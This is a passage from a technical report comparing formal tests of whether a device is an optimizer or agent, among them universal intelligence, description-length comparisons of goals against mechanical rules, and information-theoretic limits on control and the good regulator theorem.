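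They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on it too. Adding two each time continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A longer formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, and an examiner will mark that answer wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across a wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

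Averaging has an advantage over judging a device by one result. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say "yes" every time, but on that note the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who has not noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive. The dim player does better here, but in most simple environments that begin the same way, saying "yes" keeps earning money. The average therefore favours the sensible player, and by the same measure, pressing her button would not count against Alice.

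The scores also match some familiar ideas about optimization, without anyone inspecting the device's internals. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, a device can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. A learner that looks one step ahead mostly stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. But the scores depend only on actions, so a planner and a giant table of its moves get identical scores. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say they do not care whether a device succeeds by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

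Apart from any problem with the weights, the measure has two drawbacks as a definition of an optimizer. First, it has no natural zero, because some environments give full reward whatever the device does, so even a rock gets a positive score. Second, it tests how well a device serves goals set by the environment. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate model would separate the goal from the environment, since a person's pain on touching something hot arises inside the person, but they combine the two for simplicity. A device that pursues one fixed goal of its own then does badly. They give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score, below that of a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded. That score is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence but not for a definition of an optimizer, since Deep Blue is a clear example of one.

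Nobody can calculate a device's exact score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. A computation can only approach the score in the limit, so building a practical test is not straightforward (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

### The choice of reference machine

The complexity K of an environment depends on the language used to describe it. Legg and Hutter specify the language by a *reference machine*, a universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, but the weights are powers of 2, so a 10-bit change in K changes the weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter knew this could alter the ranking of devices, though they expected little change when switching between simple machines, at least for highly intelligent devices.

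Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the change can be. They mainly study AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. It gets the highest possible score by choosing whichever action has the greatest expected reward under the weights. To make AIXI fail, they build an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight and share the remaining 0.1 percent among all environments in the old proportions. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new weights satisfy the formal definition just as the old ones did, and some reference machine produces them. Measured on that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any device that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999.

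The same method can favour a rock. If 99.9 percent of the weight goes to an environment that gives the full reward as long as the device does nothing, and no reward once it acts, the rock scores at least 0.999. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a program can compute, including "do nothing", one can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

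Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, but they can't find a definition of "natural" that excludes them. One idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. In their construction for a chosen policy, however, about 10 bits are enough to run the standard machine's programs on the bad machine, even when the policy's score must come within 0.001 of the highest. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the chosen policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description. Somebody would also have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how briefly each can simulate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution.

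The head-start test is less sensitive to the choice of description language than universal intelligence is. It subtracts one description length from another, so changing the language can alter a saving by at most a fixed number of bits, and a large enough saving will remain. In universal intelligence, the same fixed number of bits becomes a factor that multiplies the weights, which may change the ranking. Someone must still choose the range of functions for the head-start test.

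### Two bottle caps

One can also hold the goal fixed and vary only the circumstances, rather than averaging over every goal. A reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on when the bottle falls over but comes off when somebody twists it, whereas the superintelligent cap would stay on even when people were determined to remove it. The reader proposed that a genuine optimizer accomplishes its role in a much larger set of environments, including hostile ones.

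Another reader asked how anyone would count or weight these environments, and observed that boulders outperform people at many tasks in realistic circumstances. For example, a boulder is much better than a person at staying in the same field for a thousand years.

The two caps can be ranked without weights only if someone restricts the environments. The superintelligent cap was supposed to stay on wherever the ordinary one does, and in other places besides, which would put it ahead under any weighting. But a factory inspector who scraps every cap with moving parts and leaves the plain ones alone would reverse the result. Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this for policies. Whenever two policies differ, some computable environment rewards one and punishes the other at the point where they diverge, so across all computable environments no policy is at least as good as another everywhere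 and better somewhere. We can still learn about bottles, kitchens and human hands by comparing the caps, but those are features of the environment.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* also compares environments, but without averaging over them. A system passes the paper's test only if it would adapt to a change in what its actions do, as the example of the thermostat connected to a cooler illustrated. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that blocks a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it stops the water.

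The paper's leading example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. A mouse that goes right finds it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and one that goes left with probability 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to going left, its choice depends on where the cheese is. It should also switch if they leave the cheese alone but make the ice carry it the wrong way 75 percent of the time.

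A further experiment distinguishes goals from the means of reaching them. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it goes, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to reach the cheese. With enough such experiments, the procedure can identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. The proof of this assumes, among other things, that every agent always makes the best available choice, so it does not cover a device that pursues a goal clumsily, like Filan's predictable but mistaken program. The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they record the mouse's position but leave out the cheese, the position will look like the goal.

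Many devices fail this test on their own. The thermostat does, and so generally do programs that have finished training, because their policies no longer change. Deep Blue would presumably fail too, even though it searches for good moves and so meets the definition by internal search. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov, the chess champion, would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened.

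The paper responds by including the process that created the device. If the designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat *together with its designers* passes. Likewise, a trained program passes together with its training. The paper presents this as an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. But this means that whether a device passes no longer depends on the device alone. If two thermostats matched atom for atom, but one came from a factory and the other formed by chance in a scrapyard, they would heat a room equally well, yet only the factory one would have a creation process that would have adapted.

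## The shortest description of what the device does

Orseau and colleagues, building on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, define a device as an agent to the extent that a goal describes its behaviour better than a mechanical rule does. Because this definition is based only on behaviour, it treats the factory thermostat and its scrapyard twin alike.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer predicts its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that it will work as designed. The observer can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction will fail if extreme cold stops the clock from working. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the thing as a rational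 agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For example, the observer might predict that a chess computer won't take a knight because it will see that it would lose a rook.

Dennett thinks that whether something has beliefs is an objective matter, but that an observer can discover them only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts. The stance works even for lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. If successful prediction were enough, lightning would be an agent, so Orseau and colleagues compare the intentional stance with a mechanical description. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat,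 the mechanical description ("if it is colder than the setting, start heating") is about as simple as the intentional one ("keep the temperature near the setting").

### Weighing a goal against a rule

Orseau and colleagues use "device" only for things best described mechanically. Below, *mechanism* replaces their term, because a "device" in this report may turn out to be either a mechanism or an agent.

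A mechanism is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output after any history of inputs and outputs. The description of an agent starts from a utility function. The observer combines this function with a model of the environment to calculate which action has the highest expected total utility, giving less weight to later utility. Few real agents always choose the best action, so the observer assumes that the device chooses it with probability 1 − ε and another action with probability ε.

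The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try, and so averages over all of them. Let x be the recorded inputs and y the recorded outputs. Each rule d has a weight w_d and each goal u has a weight w_u, and each set of weights adds up to one. Then

M_mech(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x) and M_agent(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x),

where d(y|x) is the probability of the outputs under the rule d, and π_u(y|x) is their probability if the device pursues u with occasional errors. If the observer initially thinks that an agent and a mechanism are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

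P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_mech).

One natural choice is to give a rule whose shortest program has ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), but this limits how much shorter an agent description can be than a mechanical one. Some programs consist of a general planner and a goal, and these count as mechanisms too. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, an agent description can be at most about 1,000 bits shorter than the best mechanical one, and that advantage comes entirely from not counting the planner's bits.

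Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a *speed prior*, which also penalizes a program for the time it takes to run. But the agent description isn't penalized for the time spent planning, so almost anything may now look like an agent. They suggest correcting for this by counting each bit of the goal twice. They don't derive this correction from anything more basic, so an observer who uses it should state that they did.

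### Ten steps along a corridor

Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where an object moves up, down, left or right. An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. A mechanism reacts only to its last move and to the cell ahead, which may be empty or contain a wall or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules.

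Suppose the object is in a corridor, with the red balloon to its right and the other three to its left, and it takes ten steps to the right. If its goal is the red balloon, each step is the only best move, and the probability of making all ten is (1 − ε)¹⁰. This averages 1/11 over ε from 0 to 1. The red balloon is one of four equally weighted goals, so M_agent is about 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing, since every step leads away from those balloons.

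The average over mechanisms works like a learner that starts with no expectations. It gives the first step to the right a probability of 1/4. After seeing n such steps in the same situation and no others, it gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 1/286. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore

(1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

The same calculation works in bits, because a record with probability p has a code length of log₂(1/p). The agent description takes log₂ 44, or 5.46 bits, and the mechanical one takes log₂ 286, or 8.16. A plain list of ten moves would take 20. The difference of 2.70 bits is the logarithm of the odds, which are 6.5 to 1. In general, with equal starting probabilities,

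log₂ [P(agent | record) / P(mechanism | record)] = L_mech − L_agent,

where L is the code length of the record under each description. Choosing the more probable description is the same as choosing the shorter one.

Suppose the corridor bends, so that the object takes five steps to the right, meets a wall and takes five steps up. The goal still predicts every move, so the agent description stays at 5.46 bits. But the mechanical learner has to learn separately what the object does when facing a wall and when moving up. Its description grows to 12.94 bits, and the probability that the object is an agent rises to 99.4 percent. The agent description has the greatest advantage when one goal covers many situations that a mechanical rule would have to cover one by one.

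### Six runs through the grid

Orseau and colleagues moved the object along six paths. The code lengths here convert their figures into bits.

| Path | Mechanism | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 | Almost 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 120.5 | 103.9 | Over 99.99% |
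| Heads for one balloon, then turns and goes to the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 | Almost 100% |
| Moves at random | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

The object counted as an agent even though it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there. When the object followed the walls, "turn when there is a wall in front" was a much shorter description of its behavior than saying that it wanted to avoid them. The published figures for the wall-following path differ slightly, but all of them put the probability that the object is an agent below one in 10 million.

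For the object that changed course, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent description that allows the goal to change, with a probability that falls over time. When they required a single goal throughout, the agent description took 132.9 bits instead of 43.7. That is longer than the mechanical description, so the object would have counted as a mechanism. Its moves were the same in both calculations, so the classification depended on whether the observer assumed that an agent's goal can change.

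The formula is also limited because it considers only two possibilities. It gives a mechanism a probability of 92 percent for the random path, although neither theory explains anything about that path. A plain list of the path's 100 moves takes 200 bits, fewer than either description. An observer can detect such cases by including the plain list as a third possibility. For the 25-step circular path, the mechanical description is shorter than the 50-bit list, while the agent description is longer.

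### Reading the source code

Filan objected that, under tests of this kind, a program would stop counting as an optimizer once somebody had read its code and could predict it mechanically. Dennett faced the same problem about people. In a passage reprinted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians whose physics is good enough to predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing level of the Dow Jones index. They do this by following particles, without thinking of anyone as a broker who wants to sell. If people then had no beliefs from the Martian point of view, having beliefs would depend on who was looking, but Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something.

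In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what they would miss, using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. Even when a quarter of the dots are wrong, a good code can list the exceptions in about 730 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody can find it. By this criterion, a broker's goals are real however good the Martians are at physics, because the goals still shorten the record of what the broker does.

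The same reasoning partly protects the test by Orseau and colleagues. Somebody who has all the numbers in AlphaGo's policy network can calculate its every move, but the list of numbers is still enormous. Suppose the list takes 10 million bits, while stating the goal of winning takes 1,000 and leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about each move. After 1,000 moves, the description by goal takes 3,000 bits, which is far shorter than the list whether or not anybody has read the code.

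However, the protection is not permanent. If the network always makes the same move in the same position, the code fully determines its moves, while the description by goal grows by 2 bits with every move. After about five million moves, the code is the shorter description, and the program counts as a mechanism although it plays exactly as before. This doesn't happen under Dennett's criterion, because the description by goal only has to be shorter than a plain list of moves, which grows faster.

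Orseau and colleagues also allow the weights to reflect the observer's background knowledge, which creates another difficulty. An observer who has read the code could give nearly all the weight to that one mechanism. Its description would then have almost zero length, and the agent description would immediately lose the comparison, as Filan feared. To avoid this, the observer has to keep the weights from before anyone read the code.

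The description-length test classifies boiling bubbles as mechanisms, because the physics is short and predicts more than any goal would. It also classifies Filan's example of UCB, an algorithm for choosing between slot machines, as a mechanism, contrary to Filan's verdict. UCB's rule takes a few lines and gives every choice exactly, whereas a player that made the best possible choices would often pick a different machine.

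Having the code doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a goal in it, either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple tasks sorting points into classes. They trained other programs to identify which task a network had learned from its raw numbers, but these did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not store goals in a directly readable form. This is weak evidence about optimizers, because the networks only sorted points and did no planning, and a better method might have succeeded.

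### Separating goals from mistakes

Under the error rate ε, every mistake counts as an accident, but people make systematic mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot work out both a person's goal and their pattern of mistakes just by looking for the simplest combination of the two.

Take a woman called Ann, who controls a heater that is either on or off. She turns it on in a cold room and off in a mild one. In a hot room she turns it on, which looks like a mistake. Each of these accounts fits everything she does:

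| What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| A comfortable room | Correctly, except in hot rooms |
| An uncomfortable room | Wrongly, except in hot rooms |
| To do exactly what she does | Always correctly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | Always wrongly |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule, whatever her goal |

With three kinds of room and two settings, stating what Ann does takes 3 bits. Stating which setting she prefers in each kind of room also takes 3 bits, and stating where she chooses wrongly takes another 3. The sensible account in the first row therefore takes 6 bits, and so does its opposite in the second. Each of the other accounts takes 3 bits plus a brief instruction, such as "always correctly". Any of the eight possible sets of preferences will fit if we add the right mistakes. Watching Ann for longer won't help us choose between them, because we already know what she does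 in every kind of room.

The general argument uses a *planner* p, which turns a goal R into a way of acting p(R). For any planner there is an opposite one, −p, which does with each goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. Reversing both therefore changes nothing:

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

In any language with a short way to say "reverse this", the two accounts are nearly the same length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether Ann wants comfort or discomfort. Mindermann and Armstrong also prove that accounts like those in the last three rows are always close to the shortest possible. They argue less formally that a sensible account of a real person is much longer, because it has to record each bias and its strength. For example, thinking about irrelevant digits changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs depend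 on the language, since someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the sensible account, but Mindermann and Armstrong consider such languages unreasonable.

Their result affects whether Ann is an optimizer as well as what she wants, because the last row gives her no goal at all. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. They consider only agents that always try to do well and err at random, which excludes agents that try to fail. Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions like this one *normative*, and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can establish them. They also point out that people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so people must share some such assumptions. A verdict that depends on these assumptions therefore isn't arbitrary, even though it can't be derived from behaviour and simplicity alone.

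The fixed planner also has a drawback. If a third of Ann's rooms are hot, she does the "wrong" thing a third of the time, and an observer who treats these mistakes as random needs about 0.92 bits per decision, or 92 bits for 100 rooms. The rule "on in cold and hot rooms, off in mild ones" takes a few bits and predicts every decision correctly. Ann therefore counts as a mechanism, even if she wants a comfortable room and has misunderstood the heater. Filan's program with predictable mistakes has the same problem, which arises even when nobody looks inside Ann or the program.

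### A goal for every behaviour

An even simpler test would be to check whether a device's behaviour is the best possible for some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that this would achieve little. They attribute to a device a *teleo-environment*, which combines the surroundings the device supposedly believes it is in with a signal of success that it may be unable to observe. The device's policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

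Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, such as one where success is certain whatever the device does. A stricter test would require the policy to be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones. For any deterministic policy, there is a teleo-environment where any departure from it makes success impossible. A random policy can't pass because it amounts to a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it.

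In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues. It shows that optimal behaviour has no special feature that could reveal an agent. But it doesn't address how short the description is, which is what Orseau and colleagues ask. An observer who says that a device must do exactly what it does has to state everything it does, so the description is no shorter than a mechanical one. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet be used to choose the better attribution among the many possible goals, and they doubt that such made-to-order beliefs would often help to explain a real agent.

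The verdict also depends on which policies we compare. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he succeeds one time in four, the best any driver without a memory can do. This random policy is the only optimal one for such drivers, but it is far from optimal among all drivers, since one with a memory can succeed every time. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that limits on memory can make a random policy uniquely optimal. The observer chooses which policies to compare, but the choice need not be arbitrary if there is independent evidence of what the driver can remember.

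Even the beliefs that an observer attributes to a device depend on the definition of success. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a device has already succeeded, but it can't tell. If it has, action A would bring a second success, and if it hasn't, only action B would bring a first. Since one success is enough, the best choice is B. To an observer, the device then seems certain that it hasn't succeeded yet, although the chance of that is only 10 percent. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs as if no success had yet occurred, and that these beliefs will remain consistent with what an optimal device does.

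### What the observer chooses

Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective measurement rests partly on how finely one can divide goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Description length gives a partial answer. Adding "by at least two sets" to a goal takes extra bits, which are justified only if the longer goal predicts the player's behaviour better. If both goals predict the recorded matches equally well, we choose the shorter one, but that doesn't tell us what the player would do in a match where the two goals conflicted. The choice therefore depends on which matches are on record as well as on the description language.

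The test by Orseau and colleagues works well for the mouse in a maze without cheese. When all actions are equally good, the test's agent description gives them equal probabilities, so the supposed goal does not shorten the record.

A reader of the LessWrong post *grokking the intentional stance* objected to drawing conclusions about what exists from limits on what we can know. Even if nobody could be certain that the sky is blue, there could still be a fact about its colour. Likewise, the mouse may have one definite goal even if no record of its movements would show which one. This objection is compatible with Filan's view that agency is a fact about a device's workings, but doesn't show that the view is correct.

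Abel and colleagues use the term *reference frame* for the observer's choices about boundaries, causes, goals and adaptation. On boundaries, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. On goals, they note that a utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule does.

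They call these choices arbitrary, but their discussion suggests a weaker conclusion. They leave open how an observer should choose a frame, and mention preferring the one that predicts or explains best as one candidate. The comparison by Orseau and colleagues is a rule of that kind for goals. It rules out attributing to the rock a wish to convince observers, because "it lies still" predicts the same behaviour in fewer words. It provides no such rule for boundaries, since Orseau and colleagues assume the observer has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs.

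When an observer states a choice in numbers, others can calculate how much it affects the result. If someone thinks agents are rare and gives them a starting probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in two, this adds about 10 bits to the agent's side of the comparison. The probability that the object going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent then falls from 99.9 percent to about 49 percent. The object that took a detour to the blue balloon still has a probability of about 99 percent, and the one running in circles is still classified as a mechanism. Speed in physics similarly depends on a frame of reference, but anyone can convert it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, so nobody can do the same for two observers who disagree about whether the stick is part of the person.

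## Whether narrowing the environment requires information about it

An observer can apply the test by Orseau and colleagues without considering what information a device has about its environment. Bostock's definition requires the device to gain information about its environment as well as narrow it. If no device could narrow its environment without information about it, the information requirement would be redundant. Two machines that each act on a single bit show that the two requirements are separate.

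### A lever and a switch

Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. A machine has a lever that sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before. Pulling the lever reduces the bit's entropy to 0. The machine needs no sensor, because it can pull the lever every time.

The other machine has a switch that can only flip the bit or keep it. Always flipping the bit just swaps 0 and 1, which leaves it as uncertain as before. Always keeping the bit or tossing a coin to decide doesn't reduce the uncertainty either. But if the machine first copies the bit, then flips the original only when the copy is 1, the original always ends at 0. The machine has then used one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy.

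A *blind* policy chooses actions that have no mutual information with the state of the environment, while a *sighted* policy's actions have some. Engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control. A blind policy can be designed using the probabilities of different states, and it can choose actions at random, but its actions can't depend on the environment's actual state. If a blind machine always takes the same action, it would do equally well if it were frozen so that it couldn't respond to anything.

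Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, use the switch to illustrate a general limit. Write X for the state of the environment before the device acts and C for the state of the device, which determines its action. If ΔH is the entropy that the device removes, then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C),

where ΔH_blind is the most that any blind policy could remove. Each bit of information allows a device to remove at most one bit more than this blind maximum.

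The lever has a blind maximum of 1 bit and the switch has a blind maximum of zero, so the second machine can remove only as much entropy as it has information. If its copy is wrong one time in ten, the copy holds about 0.53 bits of information. The machine leaves the bit at 1 whenever the copy is wrong, so about 0.47 bits of entropy remain. It has therefore removed about 0.53 bits, the most the theorem allows.

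### Why the limit holds

A fuller account by Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, rests on the observation that a sighted device becomes a blind one once it has chosen its action. Take all the occasions on which the device is in some particular state c. On those occasions the environment has a narrower range of states than usual, because the device has learned something. But the device now applies one fixed action to all of them, as a blind device would. It can therefore remove no more than ΔH_blind from what is left. Averaging over the device's states gives

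H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_blind,

where X′ is the environment after the action. The observation itself accounts for the rest, since H(X) exceeds H(X|C) by I(X;C). Finally, H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C), because knowing the device's state can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome. Putting these together gives the theorem.

The proof applies the blind maximum to the narrower distributions left after an observation, so ΔH_blind has to be the maximum over every possible starting distribution as well as every blind policy. This matters when, for example, a room is equally likely to be at 18, 19, 21 or 22 degrees. A heater turns 18 and 19 into 20 and leaves warmer rooms alone, while a cooler turns 21 and 22 into 20 and leaves colder rooms alone. A blind device that always runs the heater, or always runs the cooler, reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A device with a sensor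 that reports only "too cold" or "too warm" can choose the right machine and always reach 20. This reduces the entropy to 0, so one bit of information improves the result by 1.5 bits.

This is consistent with the theorem because running the heater blindly could remove more entropy from a different starting distribution. If the room were equally likely to be at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, it would remove log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The limit for a device with one bit of information is therefore 2.58 bits, and the device in the example removed 2. An observer who sees a device outperform every blind policy in its own environment can conclude that it has some information. To say how much, the observer must also know what blind policies could achieve from other starting distributions.

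A device can also gain much less from information than the limit allows. Suppose a row of five switches, set at random, resets to all zeros only if a device enters the matching five-digit code. A blind guess removes about 0.06 bits of the row's entropy. Seeing one switch first raises this only to 0.15 bits, and seeing four raises it to 2.17. Seeing all five lets the device remove all 5 bits. If the device ignores what it sees, the information makes no difference.

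### What the environment does by itself

Narrowing alone doesn't show that a device holds information about its environment. Whether a blind device can narrow its environment depends on what its actions do. Touchette and Lloyd distinguish actions that send different states to different states, which preserve entropy, from actions that send many states to one, which can lower it. The switch has only entropy-preserving actions, whereas the lever sends many states to one. Bostock's conditions exclude the lever for the same reason they exclude the broken thermostat, which ignores its input.

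The working thermostat in the house removed 2.46 bits after a first reading that supplied 0.81 bits. If it took no more readings, the theorem would imply that its heating could remove at least 1.65 bits from some starting distribution without any reading. A real thermostat keeps taking readings while the room warms, and these can supply more information. An observer who doesn't know how the heater behaves can't say how much of the narrowing was due to the sensor.

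Other environments widen the range of states. In a chaotic system, for example, small differences between states grow at each step. Suppose the range doubles at every step, whatever a blind device does. Entropy then rises by one bit per step, and a device must gather at least one bit per step to keep it constant. Touchette and Lloyd apply this reasoning to a standard method of controlling chaos, which makes small adjustments whenever the system comes near its target.

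Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, extend this kind of limit to devices that maintain a steady condition. Imagine switching off the device and measuring how fast the environment's entropy starts to rise. The device must take in information at least that fast while it is working. For example, suppose a bit flips by itself once a second on average, and a device has to keep it at 0 for a fraction ρ of the time. The required rate in bits per second is at least

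(2ρ − 1) log₂ [ρ / (1 − ρ)].

This gives about 0.49 bits per second for ρ = 0.7 and 2.54 for ρ = 0.9, and the rate grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.5 the device needs no information, because the bit spends half its time at 0 anyway. For targets between 0.5 and 1, the device that needs the least information occasionally flips a correct bit to the wrong value. If it flipped only wrong bits, every flip would reveal the bit's state with certainty, which is more information than the task requires.

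This limit also solves part of the puzzle about the thermostat in deep space, where the thermostat widens the range of temperatures. When the spaceship's heating fails, different starting temperatures all fall toward the same cold value, so entropy decreases. Leighton and colleagues' limit is then negative, so it requires no information. They show, in a different example, that a device meant to produce a wider distribution than the environment would produce by itself can do so with no information at all. The spaceship's heater could similarly run at constant power, without a sensor, and the ship would settle at a temperature where heat loss matched heat gain. The thermostat does sense the temperature, but in such constant surroundings it could keep the ship warm without doing so.

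### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper seems to make a much stronger claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In their setting, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, and the best regulators minimize the entropy of that outcome.

Suppose a heating controller can see the weather outside. On frosty days it sometimes runs the heater at full power, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes at half power, which brings it to 15. One of these outcomes is at least as common over the year as the other. If the controller always chose the more common one on frosty days, its outcomes would be less evenly spread, so their entropy would be lower. The best controllers, those with the lowest entropy, therefore never produce different outcomes in the same weather. They may still use several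 actions in the same weather if all of them lead to the same outcome, but dropping all but one makes the controller simpler without changing the result. The simplified controller follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, here the weather, and Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model.

The rule may assign the *same* action to every state. For example, the machine with the lever always pulls it, which is both the simplest policy and the best possible one. This machine satisfies the theorem while holding no information about the bit. The machine with the switch, however, needs a rule that treats 0 and 1 differently. The good regulator theorem alone therefore does not show that successful regulation requires information, because that depends on what the actions do.

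*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong post, says that the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary its author has seen on a mathematical paper, because people who make models usually do something more demanding than what the theorem requires. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem concerns how an observer can interpret any device that succeeds at regulation, so the question again involves an observer.

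Another objection is that the theorem doesn't fit an ordinary thermostat. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that senses the weather. One reader pointed out that real thermostats measure the room's temperature instead, so they respond to the outcome and have no direct connection to the weather that disturbs it. The reader concluded that the theorem doesn't cover any control system that senses the variable it controls.

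The post's author suggested dividing time into steps, so that the temperature at one step is an input to the thermostat's action at the next. The reader replied that a room thermostat has no time step, and that a chain of steps would still have to include the thermostat sensing the outcome. Conant and Ashby had already considered regulators of this kind. They argued that such regulators still receive information about the disturbance indirectly, and said that their theorem applies to them too. But extending the theorem this way makes it less informative. If the "system" is just the room's present temperature, the thermostat's "model" is the rule that it heats when the room is cold.

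The objection also shows how little information a device may need. A thermostat that sensed only the weather would need to account for how well the walls conduct heat, how powerful the heater is, how warm the neighbouring rooms are and how many people and pets are inside. A thermostat that senses the room's temperature needs none of this information, and will keep working if somebody installs a heater with twice the power. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem applies to this thermostat, because their X can be the temperature of the room just before each action.

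### Judging a regulator from one record

These results all concern probabilities over many possible states. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity in order to judge a regulator from a single run. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, producing a record x. The world then runs again with a null regulator that sends only zeros, producing a record y. The *complexity gap* is

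Δ = K(y) − K(x).

R counts as a good regulator if the gap is positive, meaning the record has a shorter description with the regulator than without it.

Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world if the two share algorithmic information,

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R),

which is the number of bits saved by describing them together. The main theorem gives a limit on how probable any particular world and regulator are, given the record:

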